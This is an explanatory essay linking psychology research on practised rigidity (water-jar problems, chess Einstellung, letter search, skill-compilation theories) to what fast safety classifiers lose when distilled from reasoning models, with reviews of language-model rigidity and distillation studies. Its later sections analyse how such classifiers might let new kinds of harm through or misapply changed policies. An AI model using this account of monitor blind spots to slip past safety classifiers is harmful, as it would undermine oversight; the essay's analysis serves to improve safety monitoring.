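# What is lost when deliberative safety reasoning is distilled into fast classifiers

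## What do people lose when a deliberate judgment becomes automatic?

AI developers use automated systems to decide whether a message to or from a chatbot is harmful. Some of these systems are language models that read a policy, the written rules on which content is allowed, and reason about the message in writing before they give a verdict. Others are fast classifiers, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Developers often train a fast classifier to reproduce the verdicts or the reasoning of a slower model. Researchers call this distillation, with the slower model as the teacher and the classifier as the student. The classifier saves time and computation, but it may judge less well than its teacher, especially on cases that nobody foresaw.

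People go through a similar change when they practise a task. A beginner works through it step by step. After enough practice, the same person answers at once, hardly aware of having worked anything out, and has attention to spare for something else. Psychologists call this change automatization. Most of what they know about what people lose through it comes from experiments that train people on one kind of problem until the answers come easily, then alter the problem. In some experiments, the practised method still works but a shorter one becomes available. In others, the practised method stops working, or the experimenters reverse the rules and tell the participants they have done so.

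### A better method goes unseen

*On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951) traces the water-jar experiment to unpublished work that Zener and Duncker did in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins turned it into a standard test in 1942. He asked people to measure out a quantity of water, usually on paper, with three jars of fixed size. In the problem that Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* retells, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units, or B − A − 2C. The subject solves five or six such problems, with different numbers but the same formula.

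The subject then gets jars of 23, 49 and 3, with a target of 20. The practised formula, B − A − 2C, works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does A − C (23 − 3 = 20). This is a "critical" problem. After two of these, the subject gets jars of 28, 76 and 3, with a target of 25. B − A − 2C now gives 42, while A − C gives 25. Psychologists call this the "extinction" problem because it is meant to break the habit. Two more critical problems then test whether the habit returns.

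Luchins tested thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% of the practised subjects missed the short route on the critical problems, and 64% then failed the extinction problem. Only 5% of a control group that had skipped the practice failed it, and nearly all untrained subjects took the short route wherever there was one. Luchins called the state induced by practice *Einstellung*, German for a setting or an attitude. The term "einstellung effect" now covers any case in which a practised solution comes to mind first and blocks a better one.

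Luchins had one group write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, and over half of them used the simplest method on the remaining problems. Some of the others thought the warning was just a few more words to remember. Pressure made people much more rigid. Luchins told 98 schoolchildren that their principal would review their speed and that the test would count towards their grades, and had the experimenters remark on how slow they were. Only three solved the extinction problem, a failure rate of 97%, compared with 58% in calm conditions. College students showed similar rigidity under time pressure, even when the experimenters had told them beforehand to use the direct method. Luchins and Edith Luchins wrote in 1950, in a passage that Psychology Software Tools reproduces, that attempts to prevent or weaken the set had mostly failed. They then tried using real jars and fluid,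 also without much success. However, *Mind the Trap* (2012) reports that mindfulness practice reduces rigidity on a computerized version of the task.

Shulman objected that someone who knows the long method can finish a critical problem in a few seconds, and that looking for a shorter one would probably take more time than it saves. If so, the 80% were being sensible. The objection seems right for the critical problems, and it is a good reason to be careful with the most-quoted figure in this literature. But it doesn't explain the extinction problem, where the long method gives a wrong answer. Shulman also ran an animal experiment in which the long way took real effort. Ten hungry rats learned a short path to food, and Shulman then used a harness to force each one along a zig-zag path about fifty times. With the harness off, they took the zig-zag far more often than they had before the forced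 runs.

Luchins claimed, without systematic evidence, that the number of practice problems made no difference beyond the first one. *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* (Crooks and McNeil, 2009) tested this claim with 81 undergraduates who had never heard of the jar problems. Each solved between 0 and 40 practice problems before the critical ones.

| Practice problems solved beforehand | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
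|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the short route on both critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Took the short route on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Luchins was nearly right about the first critical problems, where a single practice problem accounted for most of the effect. Outright failure, however, hardly appeared until people had solved 20 practice problems, and after 40, more than half of them failed. The bottom row shows that the heavily practised were also the worst at recovering. After the old formula had failed them once, most people who had solved five practice problems switched to the short route, but most who had solved 40 did not.

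Meanwhile, every group got between 95% and 100% of the practised kind of problem right, and people got faster with practice. The last practice problem took about 32 seconds for people who did only one and about 18 seconds for people who did forty. A test made up of familiar problems would have shown only improvement.

The groups were small, some with only about ten people, so the individual percentages are rough. After five practice problems, the usual number in the original design, all of Crooks and McNeil's subjects solved the extinction problem, which can't be solved by the old method, whereas 64% of Luchins's subjects had failed it. Luchins's much wider range of subjects may explain part of the gap. Still, at least for adults after light practice, missing the short cut seems to be a more robust finding than failing the extinction problem.

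### Experts and the familiar answer

Solving five or even forty jar problems doesn't make anyone an expert, so the results may reflect an early, clumsy stage of learning that real experts outgrow. Chess is a good place to check, because each tournament player has a numerical rating of strength, on a scale with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 200.

In 1990, Saariluoma gave players chess problems that had both a well-known solution and a shorter one. Ten of twelve players missed the shorter one. But they had instructions to find a mate as fast as possible, which left them little time to reconsider, and few of them were strong players. Bilalić and colleagues gave 34 much stronger players unlimited time and told them to find the shortest win. The position allowed an unfamiliar mate in three moves and a "smothered mate" in five, a combination that all young players learn. In the smothered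 mate, White sacrifices the queen to lure an enemy piece onto the king's escape square, then mates with a knight. In a second version, the experimenters moved one black bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move mate intact.

All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. All six Grandmasters found it, as did half of the International Masters and 18% of the Masters, but none of the Candidate Masters did. Everyone who missed it then found it in the version without the smothered mate, so they had the knowledge, but the familiar answer had kept them from using it.

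To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave weaker players the version without the familiar mate and identified which of them did about as well as the experts had done when the familiar mate was present. They repeated the comparison with four other positions, new experts, a five-minute limit and the more natural instruction to find the best move.

| Experts, familiar solution available | Mate problem | Four further problems | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | Mate problem | Four further problems |
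|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (5 SD above average) | 50% | 92% (with Grandmasters) | Class A (2 SD above) | 63% | 91% |
| Masters (4 SD above) | 18% | 69% | Class B (1 SD above) | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate Masters (3 SD above) | 0% | 35% | Class C (average) | 0% | 47% |

In each row, the experts play like people rated about 600 points, or three standard deviations, below them. A player that much weaker than an opponent has almost no chance in an ordinary game. The estimate is crude because each of the weaker classes had only eight players, and two groups that both score 0% could still differ a good deal in ability. The four further problems avoid that difficulty and give about the same answer, so they are stronger evidence for it.

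Laziness doesn't explain why the experts stopped short. Players who missed the three-move mate searched for about 8 or 9 seconds before they settled for the smothered mate, and players who found it needed between 7 and 10. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, a later review by the same three psychologists, describes an experiment in which they tracked the eyes of two new groups of Candidate Masters. Players in the group that had the smothered mate available said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that matter for the smothered mate, and none of them found the shorter one. Everyone in the other group, which saw the position without the smothered mate, found it. The first group's account of their own search was apparently sincere but wrong, and it would have misled anyone who used it to judge whether they had considered the alternatives.

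The effect also continued after the smothered mate was removed from the position. Players who started with this version needed 37 seconds on average to find the three-move mate. Players of similar strength who had already struggled with the other version needed 78 seconds, even though they had seen nearly the same position minutes before.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found the same pattern of eye movements with experts and novices. Players who chose a familiar move that was good but second-best kept looking at it throughout. Experts who chose the best move looked at the familiar one less and less. Something similar seems to happen with water-jar problems. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* (2022) tracked the eyes of 60 students at Nagoya University on a five-jar version of the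 task, comparing those who found a better procedure with those who did not. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* (2022) summarizes recent eye-tracking work on water jars as showing that people who never switch keep their attention on the parts of the standard solution.

Sheridan and Reingold added a condition in which the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts avoided it, and so did most of the novices. This suggests that the trap works mainly when the practised answer is good enough to raise no suspicion. But one of the four further problems that Bilalić and colleagues used had a familiar solution that loses the game by force, and the experts did worst of all on that one. Only 13% of the Candidate Masters found the right move. The familiar solution raised no suspicion because these players could not see in time that it was bad.

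The Grandmasters' success is the main evidence on the other side. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise cures inflexibility, and they note that ordinary experts also found the better move when it was easy enough. But the Grandmasters may simply have known the rarer solutions better, without being more flexible. A third experiment tried to separate knowledge from flexibility. Twelve specialists in one opening saw a position where a standard plan works, then a near-identical one where a single misplaced piece spoils it, then a third where that piece is still there but other changes make the plan good again. Four of the five Grandmasters found the plan in the third position. The other seven players, who had all correctly rejected it in the second position, rejected it again. Bilalić and colleagues grant that superior knowledge probably helped here too.

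Another reason for caution about their advice is that the experiments compare different people at different levels and do not follow anyone from Candidate Master to Grandmaster. Players who are naturally less prone to fixation may be more likely to become Grandmasters. If so, another ten thousand hours of practice would not do for a Candidate Master what it appears to have done for Grandmasters.

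Experts clearly underestimated how often players would miss the shorter mate. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to twelve other strong players and asked them to guess how many of their peers would find the shorter one. They guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, and one said that no Master would miss it. The true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%.

### The rules are reversed

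In all these experiments, the goal stays the same and people miss a better way to reach it. A different loss occurs when an answer that used to be right becomes wrong. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) studied this in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, using a task simple enough that they could count the trials it took to learn and unlearn.

A subject memorises four target letters, then watches twenty frames flash past, each with two letters, and says whether a target appeared. For four new subjects, the targets always came from one half of the alphabet's consonants, and the other letters, the distractors, always came from the other half. Shiffrin and Schneider call this consistent mapping, meaning that no letter is a target on one trial and a distractor on another. In varied mapping, letters change roles from trial to trial.

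With consistent practice at 200 milliseconds a frame, the newcomers went from catching just over half of the targets to catching about 90% after 1,500 trials. Their false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%, and they answered about a tenth of a second faster. At first they rehearsed the four letters under their breath, but after about 600 trials they reported that they had stopped. Shiffrin and Schneider then cut the frame time to 120 milliseconds, and after 600 more trials the subjects caught about 82% of the targets. They estimated that deliberate search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds a frame to do as well. In their related experiments, people using consistent mapping did about as well with four targets in mind as with one, whereas under varied mapping each extra item slowed the search. Automatic detection is therefore fast and nearly unaffected by load, and it leaves attention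 free. Chess masters get a similar benefit when they play thirty club players at once, spending about a second at each board and beating nearly all of them.

After 2,100 trials, Shiffrin and Schneider swapped the two halves of the alphabet, so the old distractors became the targets and the old targets became the distractors. They told the subjects about the swap and put the frame time back to the easier 200 milliseconds, but the hit rate still fell well below its level on the first day, when nobody had practised. The subjects took about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, a level they had first reached after about 900.

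The subjects said they went back to rehearsing the letters, so they could still search deliberately, but not as well as a beginner. Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that the old targets kept drawing their attention. Another of their experiments supports this. Subjects were told to ignore part of the display, but when a former target appeared there, it made them miss a real target elsewhere.

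People with far more practice did worse still. Shiffrin and Schneider took subjects who had done some 20,000 trials, searching for digits among consonants or consonants among digits, and swapped the targets with the distractors. The subjects detected both of two targets about 80% of the time before the swap and about 20% afterwards. They barely improved over twelve blocks of 132 trials. Eighteen more blocks at a slower pace raised their scores, but they still showed no appreciable sign of automatic detection. They already knew letters from digits, as every literate adult does, but this didn't prevent the drop. All of them had predicted that the swap would make no difference, and the result dismayed them.

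The same subjects also practiced at length with varied mapping. Their performance on that task was slower and clumsier than automatic detection, but changing from digits to consonants had almost no effect on it.

Another of Shiffrin and Schneider's experiments suggests that how much flexibility people lose as they gain speed depends on what they practise. Four new subjects trained for 24 sessions on letters that always belonged to the same two groups, but the group that held the targets was chosen at random on each trial. Once they had learned the groups, they could search for a whole group about as easily with four targets in mind as with two, and they did better than on letters with no fixed grouping. Practice had made the stable part of the task easier, but the subjects could still switch target groups from one trial to the next, so that part had stayed under deliberate control.

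These results come from very few people, four in each of the training experiments, and from spotting letters, which is much simpler than judging a difficult case. An exact reversal is also close to the harshest possible rule change, because it makes every old habit wrong. A smaller change might disrupt performance much less. Some automatic skills remain under control. Bilalić and colleagues cite studies in which typists stopped within a couple of keystrokes of noticing an error, and table tennis players adjusted the bat in the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. People whose habit has failed can still fall back on slow search, even if it is impaired, but a fast classifier has no slower procedure to use unless its developers keep one alongside it.

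Frensch and Sternberg (1989) tested changes closer to the rule changes that professionals face. They had bridge experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the experts were bothered more than the novices by changes to the game's deep structure, but less by changes to its appearance. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes the change that troubled the experts as a new bidding procedure. The usual explanation is that the experts' automatic procedures interfered with new ones, though theories differ on what practice changes.

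This experiment is easy to overinterpret. The experts still beat the novices under the new rules, and although their performance fell more, they had a much larger advantage to lose. Bilalić and colleagues make a more basic objection: a game with different rules is a different game, and bridge experts are not experts in it. That seems a fair defence of expertise, but it is less reassuring for people who apply rules that others can amend, because each serious amendment changes the task slightly and the existing experts still have to do it.

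The same complaint applies to Hecht and Proffitt's (1995) study, which found that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the surface of the water in a tilted glass. A bigger problem is that when Vasta and colleagues repeated the study in 1997 with tighter controls, the people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

A study of accountants is harder to dismiss because the task was part of their own trade. Wiley reports that Marchant and colleagues (1991) asked expert accountants and novices to read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions, and then apply it. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the law correctly.

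## Why does practice make judgment rigid?

The accountants in Marchant's study misapplied the new tax law even though they had read it. Something they retained from years of practice interfered, and psychologists disagree about what it was. One theory is that practice fills memory with past answers. The main alternative is that practice shortens the reasoning itself. Both theories explain why people get faster, but they imply different losses.

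### A memory for every trial

Logan's *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988) illustrates the first theory with children learning to add. They begin by counting, which is slow but reliable. Each time they work out 4 + 3, they also store the problem with its answer, and eventually they remember "seven" before they finish counting. In Logan's theory, every encounter with a problem leaves its own trace in memory, called an instance. When the problem comes up again, memory retrieval and the slow procedure run at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. After enough repetitions, retrieval nearly always finishes first.

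Practice makes neither the counting nor any single memory faster. It only adds runners to the race. Suppose each trace takes a random time to retrieve, with the same distribution for all of them. The chance that none of N independent traces has arrived by time t is the chance for one trace, raised to the power N. For a common family of distributions (the Weibull family), the chance for one trace is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. Raising this to the power N gives exp(−N(t/s)^k), which is the same curve with s shrunk to s × N^(−1/k). Retrieval times therefore fall in proportion to N^(−1/k). Adding a minimum time a for seeing the problem and pressing a key gives the "power law of practice":

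T = a + b × N^(−c)

Here T is the average response time after N encounters, b is the time that practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning (1/k in this example). The spread of response times should shrink with the same exponent c. According to Logan, no other theory of skill predicted this, and the experiments largely supported it.

In one of them, people checked equations such as A + 2 = C by counting through the alphabet, which typically takes a beginner 400 to 500 milliseconds per letter. They trained on ten letters from one half of the alphabet, seeing each of 80 equations 72 times over twelve sessions. For true equations that add two, Logan's fitted curve falls from about 2.4 seconds the first time people saw an equation to 0.9 seconds the last time. About a second of that drop comes in the first seven repetitions, and about half a second in the remaining 64. By the end, adding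 five took hardly longer than adding two, so people had stopped counting.

In a thirteenth session, the same people got letters from the other half of the alphabet. Each count again added about 400 milliseconds, so after 5,760 trials they still counted at about a beginner's pace. The theory predicts this because N is the number of encounters with one particular item, so someone who has done the task thousands of times has no traces of an item they have never seen.

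The power law is weak evidence for the theory, since most theories of skill predict it. The poor transfer is better evidence, although Logan grants that it would also occur if practice strengthened a single link between each item and its answer. To distinguish the two explanations, Logan had some people alternate between two kinds of judgment about the same strings of letters. In one of the two comparisons, they sped up clearly less than people who always made the same judgment, but they could estimate just as well how often they had seen each string. This suggests that they stored the traces even when the traces did little to help them respond faster.

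One result did not fit. On the hardest equations, which add five, people suddenly began to improve faster after about 24 encounters. Several said they had made up memory aids for these equations, and a strict version of the theory does not allow for such aids.

This theory also doesn't fully explain the water-jar errors. Logan's subjects were slow on new letters but could still count, whereas many of Luchins's subjects failed the problem that the old formula couldn't solve. A memory theory can explain such failures only if people facing a new problem retrieve the answers to old ones that look similar. Palmeri developed such a theory in 1997, using experiments in which people judged the number of dots in a pattern. With practice, they became fast on familiar patterns and on new ones that resembled them. Retrieving answers by resemblance makes memory useful beyond exact repeats, but it can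 also bring up an old answer where it is wrong.

### Reasoning compressed into rules

*Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) describes a different change. A beginner holds facts in mind and works out what to do with them. Practice turns this into a direct procedure, which Anderson calls knowledge compilation. Its two parts are "composition", which merges a sequence of steps into one, and "proceduralization", which builds facts into the steps so that the person no longer has to recall them.

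Take a new clerk at a parcel counter who knows that lithium batteries are on the restricted list. The clerk works with two rules:

- If a parcel contains an item on the restricted list, the parcel is restricted.
- If a parcel is restricted, refuse it.

Composition merges these into "if a parcel contains an item on the restricted list, refuse it". The merged rule omits the separate check that the parcel is restricted, because the step before it always supplied the answer. Proceduralization then produces "if a parcel contains a lithium battery, refuse it", which no longer refers to the list.

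The finished rule is quick and covers any parcel with a battery in it, including parcels quite unlike those the clerk has handled before. But if the post office takes batteries off the list, the rule still applies, because it doesn't refer to the list. The rule also fails if the post office starts accepting restricted parcels from licensed senders. A beginner would first conclude that the parcel is restricted, and could then remember the exception. The practised clerk goes straight from the battery to the refusal, skipping the step that could bring the exception to mind.

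The clerk still remembers the list and can check it again if something raises a doubt. This seems to describe the accountants well, since they presumably had familiar rules for common deductions and could also read a statute.

If people store rules of this kind, a skill should work mainly in the direction they practised. *Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) cites a study by Kessler in which people learning the programming language LISP practised either working out what code does or writing code to get a given result. They were much more fluent in the direction they had practised. Pennington and colleagues found the same asymmetry in 1995, but also some transfer to the unpractised direction. People therefore seem to keep something besides one-way rules, perhaps the facts they started with.

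### A program that drops a condition

We can read the compiled rules in a computer program, but not those in a clerk's head. Soar is a general problem-solving program that stores its knowledge as if-then rules. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how it learns new ones. When Soar has no rule for what to do next, it sets up and solves a subproblem. It then traces the result back to the facts of the original situation that produced it, and writes a new rule, a "chunk", that goes straight from those facts to the result. The chunk omits facts that played no part, so it can help with many other problems. The danger is that the reasoning may have depended on something the trace does not record.

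Suppose Soar has to decide whether to accept a parcel that contains a book. In the subproblem, it compares each item with the restricted list and attaches a warning to any match. It then applies a final rule, "if there is a parcel and no warning, accept the parcel". The book matches nothing on the list, so Soar correctly accepts the parcel.

To build the chunk, Soar looks for the facts that the final rule used. These were that there was a parcel and that the subproblem's temporary memory contained no warning. Soar can't trace a missing warning back to anything, so the chunk becomes "if there is a parcel, accept it". When the next parcel contains a lithium battery, the chunk applies before Soar starts comparing the parcel with the list, and Soar accepts the battery.

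The reasoning and the answer were both right in the first case, and the mistake came from how Soar summarized them. A sound chunk would have included the condition that nothing in the parcel was on the list. Newer versions of Soar let developers block learning from this kind of absence, which prevents the error but means the program learns less.

Judgments of harm often depend on what a message doesn't contain. Although a verdict of "harmful" usually rests on something specific in the message, "harmless" often means that someone looked for a problem and didn't find one.

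### Can practice preserve flexibility?

In 1986, the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expertise. Routine experts are fast and accurate on familiar problems, like skilled abacus users who can't explain why each bead movement works. Adaptive experts understand why their procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones. Hatano and Inagaki thought that adaptive expertise develops when the task keeps varying, when people can experiment without much risk, and when those around them value understanding as well as quick results.

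The evidence on varied practice is mixed. In 1978, Kerr and Booth had eight-year-olds throw beanbags at a target three feet away. Children who had practised from two and four feet did better than children who had practised only from three. But in 1990, van Rossum reviewed the many later experiments on varied practice of movements and found weak support for a general benefit.

Variety can also preserve flexibility by preventing a habit from forming, but people are then slower, as they were under Shiffrin and Schneider's varied mapping and when Logan's subjects alternated. In Shiffrin and Schneider's experiment with fixed groups of letters, however, people gained speed and could still switch targets, which suggests that practice should vary only the part of the task that needs to stay flexible.

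There is some evidence that knowing the reasons helps. In a 1908 study, Judd had boys throw darts at a target under twelve inches of water, after explaining to some of them how water bends light. At first the explanation made no difference. When Judd reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who had heard the explanation adjusted quickly, and the others had trouble. Judd published almost no numbers, but a 1941 experiment with air guns had a similar result. Kieras and Bovair (1984) taught people to operate a control panel. Those who first learned how the device worked were much more likely to replace an inefficient procedure with a shorter one, which Luchins's subjects failed to do.

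But people can understand a better method and still not think of it. The chess masters who missed the short mate found it easily once the familiar one was no longer possible. The idea of adaptive expertise can also be circular. If researchers identify adaptive experts by their success on new problems, the label can't explain that success. The studies by Judd and by Kieras and Bovair avoid this because the experimenters decided who got the explanation.

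### What would a distilled classifier lose?

These theories are only analogies when applied to a neural network, which stores neither a separate memory of each case nor a list of readable rules. But they still make different predictions. Suppose a reasoning model labels many messages according to a policy, and a fast classifier learns to reproduce the labels.

If the classifier works like memory in Logan's theory, its accuracy should fall as messages become less like those in its training data. A message that closely resembles a training example should tend to get that example's label, even if one added detail makes that label wrong. More training data would help, but mainly with messages similar to the new examples.

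If the classifier works more like Anderson's compiled rules, it should handle new messages of a familiar kind well, however people phrase them. Failures should appear when the policy changes, or when an exception depends on a step that the shortened rule skips. For example, a classifier that has learned to flag every request about a banned chemical would keep flagging them after the ban was lifted. A test on new messages under the old policy would not reveal this failure.

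Soar's error suggests that the classifier's mistakes would lean more toward missing harm. The label "harmless" doesn't record what the reasoning model checked for, so the classifier may learn what harmless messages usually look like. It may then let through a new kind of harm that resembles them, even though the reasoning model would have caught it.

Developers could try to give the classifier something like adaptive expertise by training it on several conflicting policies, or on the reasons for each label. If the human results carry over to classifiers, the training would have to vary whatever is likely to change later, and this might reduce performance on the familiar task.

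### Einstellung in language models

Several research groups have tested whether language models show the einstellung effect. They tested large, general models, many of which can reason in writing, so the results are only indirect evidence about small classifiers.

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice medical questions in which a familiar cue points to a wrong answer. They kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. One question describes a lethargic man taking the blood thinner warfarin who has a fictional syndrome that leaves him with no brain. Lethargy and warfarin normally suggest bleeding in the brain. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin, citing a possible brain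 bleed as one reason. The correct answer was to ask for more of the patient's history.

Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Reasoning doesn't seem to have helped much, since R1 and o1 are reasoning models and the other two are not. But Kim and colleagues prompted all the models to reason step by step, so the test didn't compare answers given with and without reasoning.

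Some of the questions are debatable. In one, a boy was born without a left arm and has lost his right arm below the elbow. Kim and colleagues treat a blood pressure reading from the right arm as untrustworthy, though the cuff normally goes on the upper arm, which he still has. But o1's answer was clearly wrong, because it proposed measuring his blood pressure on the forehead with special cuffs that do not exist.

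Newer reasoning models do much better on the same questions. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) report that Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning did not differ significantly from the physicians'. Models without reasoning still did poorly. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, the five best models were reliably right on 55% to 70%. These results suggest that reasoning can overcome the effect, but the questions had been public since February 2025, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training. The comparison group was also small, with only five physicians.

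Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report less hopeful results in *MedEinst*, which uses 5,383 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair repeats most of the original but changes the symptoms that distinguish two diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. The last three columns of the table cover only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly.

| Model | Original case right | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched to the correct one | Gave another answer |
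|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |

Chen and colleagues chose original cases where two diagnoses were almost equally likely, so some of the persistence may be chance. But random guessing between the two diseases would produce as many switches as repeats, and all four models kept the old diagnosis much more often than they switched. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms.

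This is more striking given how Chen and colleagues checked the altered cases. They used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 as judges, and kept a pair only if at least two agreed that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. Like the chess players, these models often failed to come up with the right answer themselves, though they could usually recognize it when someone proposed it.

Written reasoning can also be rigid. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3 falling back on standard solutions when given slightly changed versions of well-known maths problems and puzzles. In one example, the prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic exercise in moving disks between pegs. The model treated the statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. A classifier trained on such reasoning would inherit rigidity that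 was already present before the reasoning was removed.

The closest test to a fast classifier's situation is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), in which models answered without extended reasoning. It gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30 popular riddles and an altered version of each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

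Fascendini and colleagues also gave the models the first 40% of each riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to get the altered version wrong. A memory theory predicts this if similar problems can retrieve each other's answers.

A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. But Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, so in effect they compared practised models with unpractised people, much as Luchins compared his trained subjects with a control group. The result therefore doesn't show that people are more flexible after the same practice. Among the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the large majority of the altered riddles literally, while each of the others treated them as trick questions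 in more than a third of its answers.

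## What does a model keep of the reasoning it is trained on?

Developers can train a model on another model's reasoning and then have it answer without writing out its own. Researchers first tried this on arithmetic, common sense and the comparison of texts, where answers are fairly easy to check. Later work applied similar training to the safety of chat assistants.

### Explanations as a second exercise

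*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, as the teacher. For each task, the researchers showed PaLM about ten worked examples, each with a question, a short explanation and an answer. PaLM then wrote an explanation for every question in the training set. The student models were much smaller, the smallest having 220 million parameters.

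Each student had two exercises per question. If the question began with one tag, the student had to give the answer, and if it began with another, it had to write the explanation. Training minimized the sum of two errors:

total loss = answer loss + λ × explanation loss

Here λ sets how much the explanations count. In use, the student sees only the answer tag, so it replies at once.

The table gives the smallest student's accuracy when trained on answers supplied by people. The first two tasks ask whether one statement follows from another. People wrote the ANLI examples to fool models. CQA tests common sense, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems.

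| How the student trained | e-SNLI | ANLI | CQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Explanation first, then answer, as one text | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Explanation and answer as separate exercises | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

The students that learned to explain but answered directly did best. Those that wrote an explanation before answering did about as well as those trained without explanations, probably because such small models write poor explanations, which then lead them to wrong answers. Training with explanations also reduced the amount of training data needed. On e-SNLI, a student trained with them on an eighth of the examples beat one trained without them on the full set.

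However, the gain is large only on ANLI, and the method does not make the answer depend on the explanation. Because the student uses one network for both tasks, practice at explaining may help it pick out the relevant features of a question, but it could also learn to explain and to answer almost separately. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the results measure accuracy only on familiar kinds of questions.

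### Keeping the answers and discarding the reasoning

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) uses psychologists' names for slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) and quick, automatic thinking (System 1). The researchers used one model, Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat, as both teacher and student. They ran a slow procedure on questions without known answers, discarded the intermediate text and trained the model to give the final answers directly. They also removed answers that looked unreliable. For short questions, they sampled several answers and kept the majority one. For judgments between two replies, they swapped the order of the replies and dropped the case if the verdict changed.

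On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, the model got 30% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it used a slow method that first rephrased the question. A student trained on the slow method's filtered answers got 98%. The gain was partly due to filtering, since the student got 87.5% without it. Some of the gain also came from practice, since training the model on its own filtered quick answers raised its score to 69.5%. On puzzles about flipped coins, the student scored 76%, close to the slow method's 77%. The student also kept the benefit of a method that first rewrites a question to remove the user's opinions and other distractions.

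The experiment closest to safety classification had the model judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The slow method lists criteria, scores the replies on each criterion separately and combines the scores, at five or six times the usual cost. The students trained on comparisons from one collection, and the researchers then tested them on another, which covers eight subjects. A simple average over the subjects gives these rates of agreement with human experts:

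| Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Original model, judging directly | 58% |
| Student trained on the original model's direct judgments | 61% |
| Slow method | 66% |
| Student trained to write an evaluation, then a verdict | 69% |
| Student trained to give only the verdict | 72% |

The student that gave only a four-token verdict agreed with the experts more often than the slow method that trained it did. This is encouraging for fast classifiers, because the test questions came from a different source than the training questions. But the criteria for a good chatbot reply were probably similar in both collections, so the result is weaker evidence of how a fast classifier would handle cases that call for a new criterion.

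The method failed on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The researchers trained the model on 7,461 final answers that it had reached by step-by-step reasoning, but the trained model did poorly however they sampled its answers. Only 57% of the training answers were right, which probably contributed to the failure. The researchers attribute it to these problems needing a different kind of reasoning from the other tasks.

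### Removing the steps gradually

Another approach is to move the intermediate work into the network. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a teacher model learns to write out its steps, and a second network, the emulator, learns to predict the teacher's internal states from the question alone. A student model then uses those predicted states to answer. With GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), this method reached 97% accuracy when multiplying two four-digit numbers but only 10% with two five-digit numbers.

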